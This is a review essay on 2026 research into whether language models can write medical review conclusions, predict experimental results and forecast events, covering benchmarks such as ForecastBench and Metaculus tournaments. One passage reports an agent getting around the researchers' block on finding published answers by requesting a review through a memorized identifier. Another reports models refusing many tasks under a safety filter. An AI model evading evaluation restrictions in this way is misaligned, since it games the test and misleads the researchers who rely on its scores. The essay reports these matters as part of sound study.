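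In Ha, Favre and Portet's *MedMeta* (2026), models wrote the conclusions of 81 medical reviews from the abstracts of the underlying studies. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, with 3.17 out of 5, but it scored 2.90 when it reasoned in steps from the title alone. When the researchers reversed the findings in every abstract, all the models accepted the reversed findings and their scores fell to about 1. Ha and colleagues call this a universal vulnerability, but a reader with only those abstracts should conclude what they imply. Only someone who already knew the subject could have noticed the reversal, and the researchers had avoided very well-known topics.

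Other evidence suggests that newer models can read papers strictly. *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors* (2026) compared how people and models judged whether studies of joint and autoimmune diseases had reported everything they should. Junior reviewers tended to accept the authors' own statements, while senior experts, ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were stricter. But checking whether a paper reports its missing data is easier than judging how much the missing data undermine its result.

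Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, set the most realistic task. AI agents received the question behind each of 268 recent Cochrane reviews, searched the web for studies and wrote a conclusion. The researchers blocked the review, anything that mentioned Cochrane and any search result published after the review. They then split each conclusion into single facts. Precision measured the share of the agent's facts that the review supported, with a penalty for contradictions, and recall measured the share of the reviewers' facts that the agent included.

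The best of the eight systems in the main comparison, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, had an F1 score of 0.337, and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol reached 0.411. Without the blocking, o3-deep-research scored 0.508, largely because it could find the published answer. One agent, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, got around the block by using a memorized identifier to request a review from a database, until the researchers prevented this.

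These scores are better than they look. The reviewers' own conclusions score 0.95, but that only checks the scoring method, and nobody has tested how another team of experts would score. Two doctors who labelled the same facts for precision agreed on only 69 percent. An agent also loses points for true statements that the review doesn't mention.

Depending on the system, between 45 and 84 percent of conclusions contradicted the review on at least one fact. Agents often reversed the direction of a treatment's effect or described very uncertain evidence as solid. When the researchers read 20 of the agents' logs, they found errors in drawing the conclusion in 18 and errors in finding or choosing studies in 6. Some agents reported effect sizes that appeared in none of their sources. The agents had usually found suitable evidence, so missing text was not the main problem.

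Developers could train models on thousands of older reviews, much as they do on forecasts with known outcomes. But this would reward models for agreeing with the reviewers, who can only report what the evidence showed at the time. One question in Polzak and colleagues' test concerns a device that closes a small hole in the heart. The answer in the key, taken from a 2015 review of three trials, is that the device prevents strokes no better than drugs. In 2017, new trials found that it does prevent strokes in carefully selected patients.

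## Predicting the results of experiments

Predicting experiments is a good test of reasoning from text because a new experiment produces a result to check the prediction against. Researchers can check a model's medical review, by contrast, only against what other experts concluded. Experimenters can write down the whole set-up before they start, including who takes part, what happens to them and how to measure the outcome. A program can then compare the model's prediction with the recorded result. If that result first appeared after the model's training cutoff, the model can't have memorized it.

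The test has some limits. Chance affects every experiment, so even someone who understood the set-up perfectly would not predict the exact result. Findings sometimes leak in talks before the paper appears. Researchers often don't write up experiments that find nothing, so nobody can score predictions of their results.

### Survey experiments

Models have had their clearest success with survey experiments, in which randomly chosen participants read something, such as an argument for a policy, before they answer questions. In *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (*Nature*, 2026), Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues collected 70 preregistered experiments of this kind on representative samples of Americans, with 469 measured effects and 119,330 participants in total.

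As the economist Steve Bickley explains, the team gave GPT-4 a description of a hypothetical respondent, the message and the survey question, and asked how that person would respond. They then predicted the effect by comparing the answers of simulated respondents who had and hadn't seen the message, rather than by asking GPT-4 for it directly. If simulated support for a policy averages 54 out of 100 with the message and 50 without it, the predicted effect is 4 points.

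These predictions correlated strongly with the real effects. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 across 476 effects. At that level, a straight-line formula based on the predictions would account for about 72 percent of the variation in the real effects (0.85 squared). The correlation remained high for the many studies that became public only after GPT-4's training cutoff, so memory doesn't explain the result.

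GPT-4 was about as accurate as the average of many people's forecasts, which is usually more accurate than a typical individual's. Bickley reports that combining the model's predictions with the human ones worked better than using either alone, so the two must have made somewhat different mistakes.

GPT-4's main fault was that it predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. Neither a rank correlation nor an ordinary correlation reveals this. But if a message raises support by 2 points and the model predicts 4, the error is 2 points, the same as if it had predicted no effect. If the model exaggerates by a constant factor, researchers can divide its predictions by that factor, but they need some finished experiments of the same kind to estimate it.

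The correlations were lower for a second collection, which contained 606 effects from 15 megastudies. A megastudy tests many interventions, often on the same outcome. A model can raise its correlation on a varied collection of experiments by knowing that some topics are easier to influence than others, but in a megastudy it has to tell similar interventions apart. Expert forecasters did about as badly as GPT-4 on the megastudies, which suggests that the task is hard for anyone.

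This skill appeared quite suddenly. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared two generations of OpenAI's models on one large experiment about emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the real effects, compared with 0.07 for GPT-3.5 and 0.87 for the pooled forecasts of 119 experts.

GPT-4 came out before RLVR became prominent, and the team used it without training it on experimental results. So loose feedback and gaps in the written record did not prevent a model from predicting the results of survey experiments as well as people did.

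### From answers to actions

Survey experiments could be unusually easy for a model trained on text to predict. Participants read a message and answer a question, and the web has many examples of people reacting to messages. It is harder to learn from text whether the same message would make somebody insulate their house.

*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) compared language models' predictions with the results of a climate experiment on 59,508 people in 62 countries. The experiment tested 11 interventions, such as telling people that scientists agree about climate change, and measured belief, support for policies and an environmental action. Li and Ji had three small models simulate each participant, then compared them with two simple regressions. The models predicted individual answers nearly as well as the regressions did. But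 their estimates of the interventions' average effects were off by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 4.4 for the regressions. The regressions had an advantage, though, because they had learned from real responses and the models hadn't.

A model can simulate people's answers well but predict the effect of a message badly, or the reverse, because the effect is a difference between two averages. If a model overstates support by 20 points both with and without the message, the errors cancel and the predicted effect is right. If it is 3 points too high with the message and 3 too low without it, the answers look realistic but the predicted effect is 6 points too high. When Li and Ji gave the models examples of similar respondents, the simulated answers became more realistic, but the estimated effects got worse in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome.

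The errors were largest for the action. Belief in climate change correlated with acting on it at only 0.11 among real participants, but at 0.39 among the people GPT-4o-mini simulated. The model seems to have partly inferred what people would do from what they believe. When the researchers rewrote interventions to argue the opposite case, predicted beliefs generally moved in the right direction, but predicted actions showed no consistent pattern. This supports the modest version of the text explanation, since people write far more about their opinions than about small things they did or didn't do. But all three models were small and old, so a better model might do much better with the same text.

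Field experiments test interventions in everyday settings such as shops, schools or villages. *The AI interviewer*, a paper on automated interviewing, cites a study in which a language-model system predicted the results of 276 field experiments in economics with about 78 percent accuracy. The system was less accurate on experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. However, the experiments came from well-known economics papers, so the model's training data probably covered many of them. The same paper also mentions a simulation of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 reproduced 76 percent of the main effects but only 47 percent of the interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another.

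Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, guarded much better against models remembering the results. The study used plans that researchers had registered for experiments whose results first appeared in 2026. Without seeing the papers, a model wrote questions from the plans, such as how certain pricing rules would affect the chance that a visitor to a shop buys something. Most of the 14,103 questions had no closely matching result in the papers, which left 1,459 questions from 36 papers. Six models then forecast the effects without web search or other tools.

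GPT-6 Astra had the latest training cutoff, so Vivalt could test it only on the 862 questions from papers released from May onwards. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, or about half a point on an exam where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. But most effects in economics are small, so always predicting a small effect can get close. Predicting the average effect found in the other papers gave a median error of 0.082 standard deviations.

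Some of the remaining error is noise in the experiments themselves. If a trial has a standard error SE, even someone who knew the true effect would have an expected squared error of SE² when compared with the trial's result. Vivalt therefore subtracts this amount, with *f* for the forecast and τ̂ for the reported effect:

$$(f-\hat{\tau})^2-\mathrm{SE}^2$$

The table gives averages for the 538 questions from May onwards with a known standard error.

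| Forecast | Mean squared error | After subtracting noise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0236 | 0.0145 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.0414 | 0.0323 |
| No effect | 0.0474 | 0.0383 |

About 39 percent of GPT-6 Astra's squared error comes from noise, which no amount of training or reading could remove. With that noise subtracted, the model's error is 62 percent smaller than the error from always predicting no effect.

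The models did not exaggerate effects as GPT-4 had. For three of the newest models, a line of best fit through the results from May onwards had a slope between 0.86 and 0.90. The ideal slope is 1, and a model that predicted every effect at twice its actual size would have a slope of 0.5. Vivalt used newer models and asked them for the effects directly instead of having them simulate respondents, so either change could explain the improvement. The models also gave a range for each effect that should contain the result 80 percent of the time. For five of the six models, the range contained the result between 75 and 83 percent of the time, and errors tended to be larger when the range was wider.

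These results are strong evidence that models can use text to forecast what people do, not just what they say. They don't show whether models beat economists, because Vivalt has no human forecasts for the same questions. A few badly predicted papers account for much of the average error, so a different set of 36 papers could give a noticeably different figure. The study also favoured experiments with detailed plans, whose results may be easier to forecast. Longer plans tended to produce better forecasts, perhaps because they contained more information or because they described more predictable studies.

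### Experiments in the natural sciences

BrainBench, an early neuroscience test from 2024, presented two versions of a study's summary, one with the real results and one with altered results, and asked which was real. According to The Decoder's *LLMs can outperform neuroscientists at predicting research outcomes*, language models were right 81.4 percent of the time and 171 neuroscientists 63.4 percent, where guessing would score 50 percent. A model with extra training on neuroscience reached 86 percent, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Experts in Predicting Study Outcomes*. Since the models clearly beat the experts, unpredictable results can't fully explain the experts' low score. But recognizing the right result is much easier than producing it, and an altered summary may contain small inconsistencies that give it away.

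In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked models for the results themselves. They wrote 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology reported after March 2025. About 40 percent of the questions are multiple-choice, and the rest ask for a number or a written answer. The team turned off web search so that the models couldn't find the papers.

The 15 models got between 14 and 26 percent of the questions right, and experts in the relevant subfields got about 20 percent. Someone who guessed on the multiple-choice questions, which have three or four options, and left the rest blank would score 10 to 13 percent on the whole test.

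The experts were much better than the models at recognizing what they could predict. They rated each question from 1 to 5 for how feasible it was to answer without running the experiment. Their accuracy was about 5 percent on the questions they rated least feasible and 80 percent on those they rated most feasible. The models also rated the questions, but their accuracy was about 20 percent whatever rating they gave. For a laboratory, this is a more serious weakness than the models' low average accuracy, because a chemist can skip an experiment when a reliable expert is sure of the result, but could not use these models' confidence to decide which experiments to skip.

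The models were also more accurate on questions that the experts had rated as more feasible, so the ratings must reflect something about the questions themselves, not only which subjects an expert happened to know. This favours the explanation that many of the questions rated less feasible were unpredictable, at least from what they described. The experts can't have given the top rating to more than about a fifth of the questions, or their average accuracy would have been higher than 20 percent.

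Sehwag and colleagues also tested whether the models lacked background knowledge. Adding relevant facts chosen by experts raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average. Much of that gain didn't come from new information, because most models did worse when given only the facts that were new to them. When the models wrote their own background notes, their accuracy usually fell. So missing facts explain little of the shortfall, although a fact that no paper had reported could still have been decisive. The best models in this test were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which are now about a year old.

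### Agents with a computer and eight hours

*Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models and gave them far more help. Each task describes a set of laboratory experiments that differ in some respect, and an AI agent has to rank them by the measured outcome. In one task, 13 chemical reactions differ only in one additive, and the agent ranks them by how much product they yield. The agent has up to eight hours, a powerful graphics processor and web access. It may run any simulation but may not look for the study's results. The score is the rank correlation between the agent's order and the measured one.

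The 100 public tasks come from 85 recent papers, and the 16 private tasks come from unpublished experiments. The researchers tested 12 models, one of them at two levels of effort. The table shows some of the results. The adjusted mean is an estimate of what each model would have scored on all 100 public tasks.

| Model | Public tasks scored | Adjusted mean | Private tasks scored | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
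| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44 | 0.478 | 3 | 0.420 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium effort | 100 | 0.431 | 12 | 0.297 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99 | 0.424 | 14 | 0.405 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 30 | 0.421 | 2 | 0.214 |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 100 | 0.409 | 12 | 0.322 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100 | 0.254 | 16 | 0.324 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 98 | 0.227 | 15 | 0.392 |

Every model did better than chance on average, but none was reliable. In a typical run, the agent put 64 percent of pairs of experiments in the right order, where guessing would get 50 percent. On individual tasks, the models' rankings beat 95 percent of random rankings only 34 to 52 percent of the time.

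Claude Opus 5.5's first place is uncertain because it refused 56 of the public tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 refused 69. A safety filter for biological risks blocked both models on every medicine task and most biology and chemistry tasks. The adjusted mean corrects for the difficulty of the tasks a model completed, but it assumes that each task is equally hard for every model, which isn't true here. Tu and colleagues attribute about half of the variation in scores to particular models doing unusually well or badly on particular tasks. Among the models with a score on all 100 tasks, GPT-6 Astra at medium effort did best.

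The choice of public tasks also affects the scores. Experts left out series in which the outcome rises or falls steadily with one quantity, such as concentration, because a model could do well by extending the trend. They also avoided groups of experiments with nearly equal outcomes. After trial runs, the researchers picked most of the final tasks partly for their difficulty, which they judged mainly by how well GPT-6 Astra did. A score of 0.43 therefore reflects performance on deliberately difficult experiments, and GPT-6 Astra might score somewhat better relative to other models on tasks chosen without using its results.

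Nobody used model scores to choose the experiments for the private tasks, and no model could have read their results. Twelve of the thirteen configurations still ranked them significantly better than chance, which is good evidence that the models were not just recalling results. The order of the models changed a great deal between the public and private tasks. Qwen3.8-Max, for example, came last on the public tasks but had one of the higher private scores. But with at most 16 private tasks per model, the differences between models could easily be luck.

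In two of the private tasks, how well the agents predicted results depended on the property they were predicting. When they ranked ten battery electrolytes by how well they conduct electricity, all thirteen configurations scored between 0.89 and 0.95. When they ranked eight electrolytes of the same kind by the range of voltages they withstand, the configurations scored between −0.55 and 0.07, even though the descriptions gave the same kind of information in both tasks.

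Tu and colleagues compare the agents with random rankings and with one another, but not with human scientists, so it isn't clear how much of the shortfall a good chemist could avoid.

### More computing and shared mistakes

Extra computing didn't help. At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra typically worked almost five times as long as at medium effort and cost about five times as much, but its average score was 0.022 lower. That difference could be due to chance, but the data rule out a gain of more than about 0.03. When agents revised a complete ranking, they made it worse about as often as better.

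The agents spent much of their effort calculating the wrong thing. In one task, all thirteen ran quantum-chemistry calculations for between 4.7 and 8 hours to rank eight light-emitting compounds by how efficiently they fluoresce. A compound fluoresces inefficiently if it loses absorbed energy in other ways. Five agents ranked the compounds by these losses and scored between 0.55 and 0.88. Four ranked them mainly by how strongly they emit light and scored between −0.50 and 0.17. The agents' calculations were similar, so their scores depended mainly on which quantity they thought was important.

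Some agents did well on such tasks with the same information, which counts against the unpredictability explanation for them. The best of thirteen attempts at a small task will often look good by luck, but repeated runs suggest that luck wasn't the only reason. When Tu and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra five more times on 29 of the tasks, it tended to do well on the same ones as before. Different models evidently produce the best ideas about different experiments.

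The agents' rankings agreed with one another much more than with the measurements, with average correlations of 0.52 and 0.33. If each agent had a correlation of 0.33 with the truth and their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree with one another at only about 0.33², or 0.11. So they must share a great many mistakes. This limits what one can gain by asking several of them. If *k* agents each have correlation *r* with the truth and *c* with one another, the correlation of their average with the truth is roughly

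$$\frac{r\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1+(k-1)c}}$$

This gives 0.78 for thirteen agents with unrelated mistakes, but only 0.44 with the agreement that Tu and colleagues found. Agreement among thirteen agents is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among thirteen independent opinions.

The agents tend to assume that an outcome keeps rising or falling as a condition changes. In one task, they ranked a strain sensor's responses at four temperatures. Ten of the thirteen agents put the results in order of temperature and scored 0.22 or −0.22, depending on the direction. Claude Opus 5.5 reasoned that the sensor would behave differently at the highest temperature and scored 0.978. Across the tasks with such a condition, the agents predicted a steady rise or fall for a quarter of the groups, but only 11 percent of the real results had one. However, the experts had deliberately left out many experiments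 where this assumption is right, so it would work better in an ordinary laboratory.

The agents were also poor judges of their own work. In the 63 reports where they stated an expected score, they overestimated it by 0.20 on average, and their expectations were almost useless for telling good rankings from bad ones. SciPredict found a similar problem, but Vivalt found that wider ranges went with larger errors. Several of the models in *Science Prediction Universe* are at least as new as Vivalt's, so newer models can't fully explain the difference. Economic outcomes may give better clues about how much an effect could vary. A forecaster can tell from the plan that a small trial will give a noisy result, but it is harder to know that one has chosen the wrong chemical mechanism.

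An agent could discover such a mistake by measuring a few of the experiments and comparing the results with its ranking. These agents were given no measurements, and they couldn't get any by running simulations or working for more hours. That fits the feedback explanation, but testing it directly would require training models on real results and seeing whether they improve.

### Training on past results

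*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could tell which of two research ideas, such as two ways to get past a chatbot's safeguards, had performed better on a set of benchmarks. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of ideas with known results and let it look up earlier papers. It picked the better idea in 77 percent of 1,585 pairs that appeared after its training cutoff. OpenAI's o3, which had no such training, did no better than guessing, even with the same papers.

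This is some of the best evidence for the feedback explanation. o3 couldn't predict the results well from what it had read, but GPT-4.1 learned to predict new results by practicing on known ones. The study also shows that experts and a model without this training can both fail to predict results that are partly predictable. On questions about language processing, human experts were right 48.9 percent of the time, which is about chance, while the trained system was right 64.4 percent of the time on the same kind of question. It scored 63.6 percent on unpublished ideas, which suggests that it had learned more than which kinds of idea get published. LM2LM also relied on measured results to make its predictor more accurate and keep it accurate.

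There is similar evidence from social science. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million answers from about 400,000 participants in 210 experiments. In studies the models hadn't seen, the best model came 36 percent closer to the distribution of people's answers. That isn't enough to conclude that it predicts effects better, because Li and Ji's results show that more realistic answers can come with less accurate predictions of effects. A developer who wants accurate predictions of effects should test and reward that accuracy directly.

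Collecting enough results for this kind of training would be expensive in most sciences. Experts spent 7,380 hours preparing the 405 questions in SciPredict, at a cost of $336,000. That is about 18 hours and $830 per question, not counting the cost of the experiments. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues could gather thousands of examples from conference papers because machine-learning researchers usually report scores on shared benchmarks. Chemists use different materials, instruments and procedures from one paper to the next, so somebody has to reconstruct each experiment before a program can score a prediction of its result.

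## Forecasting events from published information

An election or an interest-rate decision settles a forecast on a known date, and the outcome is soon public, so nobody has to reconstruct it from a laboratory's records. The evidence beforehand is mostly text. A political analyst in London and a language model both learn about a Nepali election from published reports, so one can compare their forecasts fairly directly.

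One can also compare both with a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 costs 36 cents, the traders as a group put the chance at about 36 percent. These prices are good forecasts, so a model that can see the price in a test will do well by repeating it, without reading any evidence.

### How a forecasting system works

A language model's knowledge stops at its training cutoff, so developers build a program around it that directs its research. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) describes one of the best such systems, made by the company Cassi AI. The system breaks the question into smaller ones, writes search queries, retrieves recent pages, and filters them for relevance and date. Several models then make forecasts, and another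 model analyses their reasoning and gives the final probability.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, asked a similar system from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system took five minutes, cost $8, and gave a probability of 7 percent, citing 212 sources. Its main reason was that several unlikely things would all have to happen, including a remedy that works against more than 200 viruses and wide use of that remedy for a mild illness. A rival company's system gave 8.8 percent, and a human expert gave 5 to 10 percent. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but nobody can score these forecasts until 2040.

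Good forecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often events of the same kind happen. The forecasting site Metaculus instructs its simple bots to put extra weight on the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's own studies and other research, reports that 40 percent of the top 15 prize-winning bot makers in one tournament calculated base rates rigorously, compared with 7 percent of the lower-ranked half of winners.

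In BLF, the system Murphy (2026) describes in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, the model keeps a running record of its probability, the evidence on each side and the open questions, and uses it to choose the next search. One question was whether WorldAtlas.com would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025, after President Trump had ordered the Gulf of Mexico renamed. In one run, the model started at 50 percent and dropped to 5 because attempts at renaming usually fail. It rose to 65 after it found the order and evidence that Google Maps had changed its label. Further searches didn't change the estimate. While writing its final answer, the model lowered the estimate to 28, taking into account that the site used fixed map images that somebody would have to edit by hand. The site did not make the change in time.

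The other four runs missed this point, and the five forecasts averaged 57 percent. That averaged forecast had a squared error of 0.32. The individual runs had a mean squared error of about 0.36, and the best run had 0.08. An averaged forecast never has a worse Brier score than the mean score of the forecasts in it. It is usually worse than the best of them, but nobody knows beforehand which one that will be.

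Some developers then push the average away from 50 percent, because language models tend to hedge. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, do this in a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. They turn the average *p* into a new forecast *q* by multiplying its log odds by a constant *d*:

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = d\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

They set *d* to √3, which turns 60 percent into 67 and 80 percent into 92. This helps when the average is on the right side of 50 percent. It would have raised the WorldAtlas forecast from 57 to 62 percent, making it worse. Metaculus found that a similar correction improved its bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions, but Murphy found no clear overall gain with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer models may need less correction.

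Researchers also disagree about whether another model should combine the forecasts. When Alur and colleagues asked a model to read ten forecasts and produce a better one, it did worse than a plain average because it gave too much weight to outliers. The model did slightly better than the average when it looked for factual disagreements, ran searches to resolve them, and overruled the average only when it was confident. Murphy tried a similar method and found it worse than averaging.

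Murphy tested Bayes' rule as a way to combine the evidence within a run. On 80 questions, Murphy had a model rate how typical each search result would be if the answer were yes and if it were no, then computed the probability from those ratings. The Brier score was 0.117, worse than the 0.088 the model achieved by judging the probability itself at each step. The best version of the calculation gave each result only about a third of its stated weight. One likely reason is that successive searches return the same facts, so the full weights would count them repeatedly, like the copied newspaper stories discussed earlier.

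### ForecastBench

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known test of AI forecasting. All its questions are about the future, so nobody can have memorized the answers, and a new set comes out every two weeks. A program generates some of the questions, called dataset questions, from regularly updated statistics. An example might be whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10 percent. The deadlines for these questions range from a week to ten years away. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and many concern single events. Each comes with the market price or crowd forecast from the day the organizers assembled the set, ten days before forecasts were due.

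The human baseline dates from July 2024. The organizers recruited 39 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate probability forecasts, and used the median of their answers to 200 questions. They also surveyed 500 members of the public. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Forecaster | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
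| General public | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with market prices | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without them | 0.138 | 0.133 | 0.136 |

The superforecasters' lead over the best model was statistically significant (p < 0.001). Giving the models news articles didn't help, probably because the search was poor. In Alur and colleagues' tests, a weak search program barely improved forecasts on the same questions, while one that let the model choose each search based on earlier results lowered the Brier score from 0.123 to 0.114.

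Later systems answered different questions from the superforecasters, so their raw scores are not comparable. The organizers now adjust for difficulty. For dataset questions, a statistical model estimates difficulty from how all the entrants did. For market questions on the main leaderboard, difficulty is the squared error of the market price *m* on the day forecasts are due. With *p* for the forecast and *o* for the outcome, the adjusted score is the average of

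$$(p-o)^2-(m-o)^2$$

A negative score means the forecaster beat the market. The leaderboard then adds *C*, the market's average squared error over all questions, to the score. It converts the result, *S*, into a "Brier Index" of 100 × (1 − √*S*), where higher is better. The superforecasters' adjusted score on market questions is −0.0173. With *C* at 0.0769, *S* is 0.0596 and the index is 75.6.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the leaderboard's code and data, reports that the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed. The newer questions were harder for the market, which raised *C* by more than a third. Readers can therefore compare two forecasters' indexes from the same day, but not an April index with an August one.

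### From a clear human lead to likely parity

In October 2025, superforecasters had an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 on ForecastBench, compared with 0.101 for the best language model (lower is better). The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, projected that models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a 95 percent interval from December 2025 to January 2028. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that in April 2026 superforecasters scored 80.3 on market questions and the nearest AI entrant scored 75.8, on a measure where higher is better.

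AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several had "likely reached parity" overall, and that Cassi's system had become the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance 41 percent of the time (p = 0.41). The figures were 16 and 15 percent for two entries from xAI and 14 percent for one from Google DeepMind. These results are consistent with equal accuracy but don't establish it, because a p-value of 0.14 could easily occur even if the superforecasters were more accurate.

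The institute acknowledged that the intervals overlapped substantially and that the results fitted parity better than an AI lead. It also warned that the comparison relies on extrapolating from forecasts people made in 2024, which becomes less reliable over time. By August, only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved, and no later AI system had answered those questions in the same round.

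A new round with superforecasters would largely solve this problem. The institute announced one for autumn 2026, but no result seems to have appeared by early December. Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), written in November after conversations with people at the institute, still cites the July announcement as evidence of parity.

### Ten professionals against the bots

Metaculus runs a more direct comparison, in which people and bots answer the same questions at about the same time. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes its spring 2026 tournament. Metaculus gave 297 questions to 173 bots, and ten professional forecasters, chosen for their past accuracy, answered 99 of them. The organizers hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them. To compare the two groups, the organizers chose the ten best bots using only the other 198 questions, then compared those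 bots' combined forecasts with the professionals' combined forecasts.

If the bots give probability *b* to what happens and the professionals give it *h*, the bots' score on a yes-or-no question is

$$100\ln\frac{b}{h}$$

A score of zero means the bots and the professionals tied. Suppose the bots give an event a 60 percent chance and the professionals give it 70 percent. If the event happens, the bots score −15. If it doesn't, the bots score +29, because they gave the actual outcome a 40 percent chance and the professionals gave it 30 percent.

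| Tournament | Bots' average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.0 |

The summer result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), and its approximate interval is calculated from the reported p-value of 0.935. A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18 percent lower, in relative terms, than the professionals did. By spring 2026, the difference was about 1 percent.

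These tournaments are too small to detect a slight difference between the professionals and the bots. Given how much the scores varied in spring, a tournament would need about 840 questions for a true difference of 1.25 points to reach two standard errors. The professionals did better on 64 percent of the questions, but the bots tended to have larger margins on the questions where they did better.

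People did better in the individual rankings. Nine of the ten professionals finished above every bot in spring, and four of ten did in summer. But Metaculus let the professionals see and discuss each other's forecasts, while the bots worked alone. This may explain why individual professionals were well ahead when the teams were nearly level. Metaculus also ranked entrants by total score, which penalized bots that missed questions.

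Adding more bots to a team didn't necessarily help. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the best ten. In spring, nearly all of the best ten used recent versions of OpenAI's GPT-5, which suggests that better underlying models account for much of the progress. *AI Forecasting in 2026* estimates that a well-designed research program adds as much as about nine months of progress in those models.

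Some human forecasters now rate language models more highly than they used to. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) recalls writing a year earlier that the best models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. By August he thought they were close, and bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament. The Cup has only about fifty questions a season, so luck strongly affects its rankings. De Neufville works with Preseen, which makes forecasting bots.

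### Comparing forecasters with the market price

A system that matches superforecasters on market questions may have interpreted the news as well as they did, or it may have relied on the market price. Dominus found that 442 of 527 ForecastBench entries did significantly worse than the market, and that none did significantly better after a correction for multiple tests.

The test compared the entrants with the price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the price they were shown. Dominus describes the result, not quite accurately, as doing worse than the older price. The newer price had a better Brier score (0.0767, compared with 0.0843), so an entry that copied the price in its prompt would also tend to fall short. Only a system with web access could have looked up the newer price. A fairer count comes from the published leaderboard, where 204 of 273 entries, about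 three quarters, scored no better than an entrant would by copying the price it was shown.

"None did better" also needs qualifying, because the test could easily miss a system with a modest advantage. With 527 entries, a single winner would have needed a p-value below about 0.0001 to survive the correction. The superforecasters beat the market with an uncorrected p-value of 0.017, and Cassi's system did so with 0.004. Dominus argues that these uncorrected figures are fair to use because other people had singled out both entries beforehand. That is reasonable for the superforecasters. But the Forecasting Research Institute had singled out Cassi's system because it led the same leaderboard, so the system's p-value probably overstates the evidence.

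Dominus also compared ForecastBench's own simple runs of each model with and without prices. The median index was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Always answering 50 percent scores 50, and copying the price scores 70.9. The models had no access to news, so their low score without prices is mainly due to not knowing what had happened since their training. The score with prices is stronger evidence against their reasoning, because they would typically have scored higher by copying the price.

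The original ForecastBench paper shows the same pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on market questions improved from 0.133 to 0.107 when it was given the market price, but Alur and colleagues calculated that the price alone would have scored about 0.097. Superforecasters scored 0.074, clearly better than the price. The paper's scoring also favoured copying the crowd. Karger and colleagues scored forecasts on unresolved market questions against the crowd's latest view, so a model that repeated the crowd could get a nearly perfect score.

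Murphy's results are good evidence that BLF beats historical frequencies, but only weak evidence that it beats a market. On 400 past ForecastBench questions, BLF scored 3.4 index points higher than a baseline that used the market price for market questions and historical frequencies for dataset questions, a difference Murphy reports as significant. The advantage was 4.5 points and statistically clear on dataset questions, which have no market price. On market questions it was 2.3 points and could easily have been luck: BLF was 0.1 points behind the price in one of the two rounds and 5.1 ahead in the other.

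In *Not So Fast* (2026), Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to the parity announcement. It correctly noted that AI systems are being compared with a two-year-old human result, a point the institute had also made. Its objection that the superforecasters had worked largely alone is only partly true, because they could see and discuss each other's forecasts from about halfway through the nine-day exercise. But they didn't update their forecasts afterwards as events developed, which they would have done for a client.

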